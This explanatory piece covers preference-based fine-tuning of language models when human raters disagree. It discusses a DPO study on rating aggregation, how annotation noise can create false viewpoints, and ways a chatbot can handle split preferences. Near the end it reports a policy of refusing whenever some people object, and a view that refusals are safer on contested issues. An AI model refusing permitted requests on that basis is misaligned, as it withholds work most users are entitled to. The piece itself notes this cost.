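In a study presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Ali and colleagues used DPO to fine-tune seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on their participants' ratings of responses. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers.

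The choice of rater group had a small effect on the models' scores. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. In each case, the model with the worse score was trained on ratings from the group that had judged the original responses more leniently.

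Toxicity also fell more with finer rating scales. Compared with no fine-tuning, fine-tuning on five-point ratings reduced it by 0.242, on three-point ratings by 0.225 and on binary ratings by 0.198. The binary version left out neutral ratings, so it contained less data as well as less detail.

The largest differences came from how the researchers combined conflicting ratings.

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
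|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest category | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal, because keeping every rating was 53% more effective than majority voting. But the datasets they compared may have differed greatly in size. Participants gave 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, so keeping every rating leaves about three times as many examples as keeping one label per response. People disagreed at least slightly on about 85% of responses, so the set limited to unanimous responses probably contained only a few hundred ratings. Ali and colleagues do not report making the datasets the same size.

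The averaged ratings are the most informative comparison, because they do almost as well with only one label per response. An average keeps some information about degree that a majority vote discards, but it loses the dissenting view. Averaging also beat using a single person's rating, as expected if much of the variation were noise. The experiment therefore gives good reason to avoid majority votes on a five-point scale, but only weak evidence that minority viewpoints improved the models.

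The outcome measure couldn't have detected whether a model represented disagreement among people, because GPT-4o-mini applies one standard of toxicity. A model that reflected the views of people who find fewer things toxic would have scored worse.

### When noise becomes a viewpoint

All these methods assume that the variation in the labels is worth reproducing. If the 50–50 vote on the recipes came from people with no preference choosing at random, a calibrated set would still contain a function for each recipe, and Yao and colleagues' method would still learn two beliefs. The model would then present two camps that don't exist. This objection is serious because people often give different answers to the same question.

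Annotation errors can even produce a viewpoint that nobody holds. Suppose everyone prefers working code to broken code, but each annotator clicks the wrong response 10% of the time. Working code then gets 90% of the vote on every pair. Two functions together fit these votes perfectly if one always prefers working code and has a weight of 0.9, while the other always prefers broken code and has a weight of 0.1. A developer who samples from the two in proportion to their weights would give one user in ten a model that has learned to write broken code.

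Halpern and colleagues have a partial answer, although they designed it for extreme views, not errors. They compute how often each function disagrees with a randomly chosen person and remove those that disagree much more often than the best possible function does. Here the broken-code function disagrees 90% of the time and the best possible function 10%, so the broken-code function is removed, and the set's average error rises only to 0.01. They prove that such pruning never worsens calibration too much, but the guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. If every pair split 50–50, every function would disagree with half of the population, and this test could not tell them apart.

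Pruning would also remove a sincere 10% who want the opposite of everyone else. With anonymous votes, a developer can't keep this group while dropping the misclicks.

Methods that link labels to the people who gave them are less exposed to annotation noise. If someone answers at random, their labels don't help predict one another, so a personalised model has little to learn from them, though a fixed habit would still look like a preference. Asking annotators to label some items more than once would also help, if the developer trains the model to represent only the disagreement that persists across repeats.

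The harm from noise depends on how the developer uses the model. When a distributional reward model wrongly flags a pair as divisive, a developer who responds by asking more people only collects a few unnecessary labels. The mistake is more harmful if it leads the chatbot to present users with both sides of a dispute that doesn't exist.

### Deciding what to do about a split

Suppose the developer knows that the two camps really do prefer different recipes. The chatbot still has to answer the next request for a pancake recipe, and the vote doesn't determine how it should answer.

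Halpern and colleagues describe three ways of using a calibrated set of functions. The chatbot can generate an answer for each function and either show them all or merge them into one. It can pick the function that fits the user's stated preference. Or it can pick a function at random, with probability proportional to its weight, which they recommend for creative work such as stories, where variety is valuable in itself.

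Random choice does little for users who know what they want. For the invented pair, it gives each user the recipe they prefer half the time, so it satisfies the same share of requests as always writing the short one. With a 70–30 split, always following the majority satisfies 70% of requests. Choosing in proportion to the split satisfies only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), though it spreads the unsatisfied requests more evenly between the two groups.

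For recipes, the chatbot can do better by asking users what they want, by giving a short version with the explanations below, or by remembering what they chose last time. But questions slow people down, including two versions makes the answer longer, and remembering choices requires the chatbot to store information about its users. Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation can reinforce people's biases, which is one of their reasons for keeping the set small.

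A fixed rule is sometimes better than any of these. Zhang and colleagues mention a policy of having the chatbot refuse whenever some people think it should. This is consistent and easy to explain, but if 5% of people object to foie gras recipes, the other 95% can't get them either. Halpern and colleagues don't want the model to mirror the population on highly contested issues, where they often consider a neutral answer or a refusal safer. They add that too many refusals make a system less useful and that an answer can seem neutral while its framing favours one side.

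A chatbot shouldn't serve some preferences, even if they are sincere and stable. In the MultiPref pair about physically disciplining a pet, an annotator may really want the list of methods and still want it next month. A personalised reward model would learn to favour responses that provide it. Rarity alone doesn't determine which preferences to exclude. Pruning outliers and giving less weight to strong departures from a global model would both tend to suppress an unusual but harmless taste, and both would leave a harmful preference alone if enough people shared it. Oh and colleagues distinguish preferences that depart from the global model from preferences for harmful content. A developer who wants to exclude harmful preferences has to say what counts as harm and defend that rule openly, because it can't be derived from the vote share or the spread of rewards.
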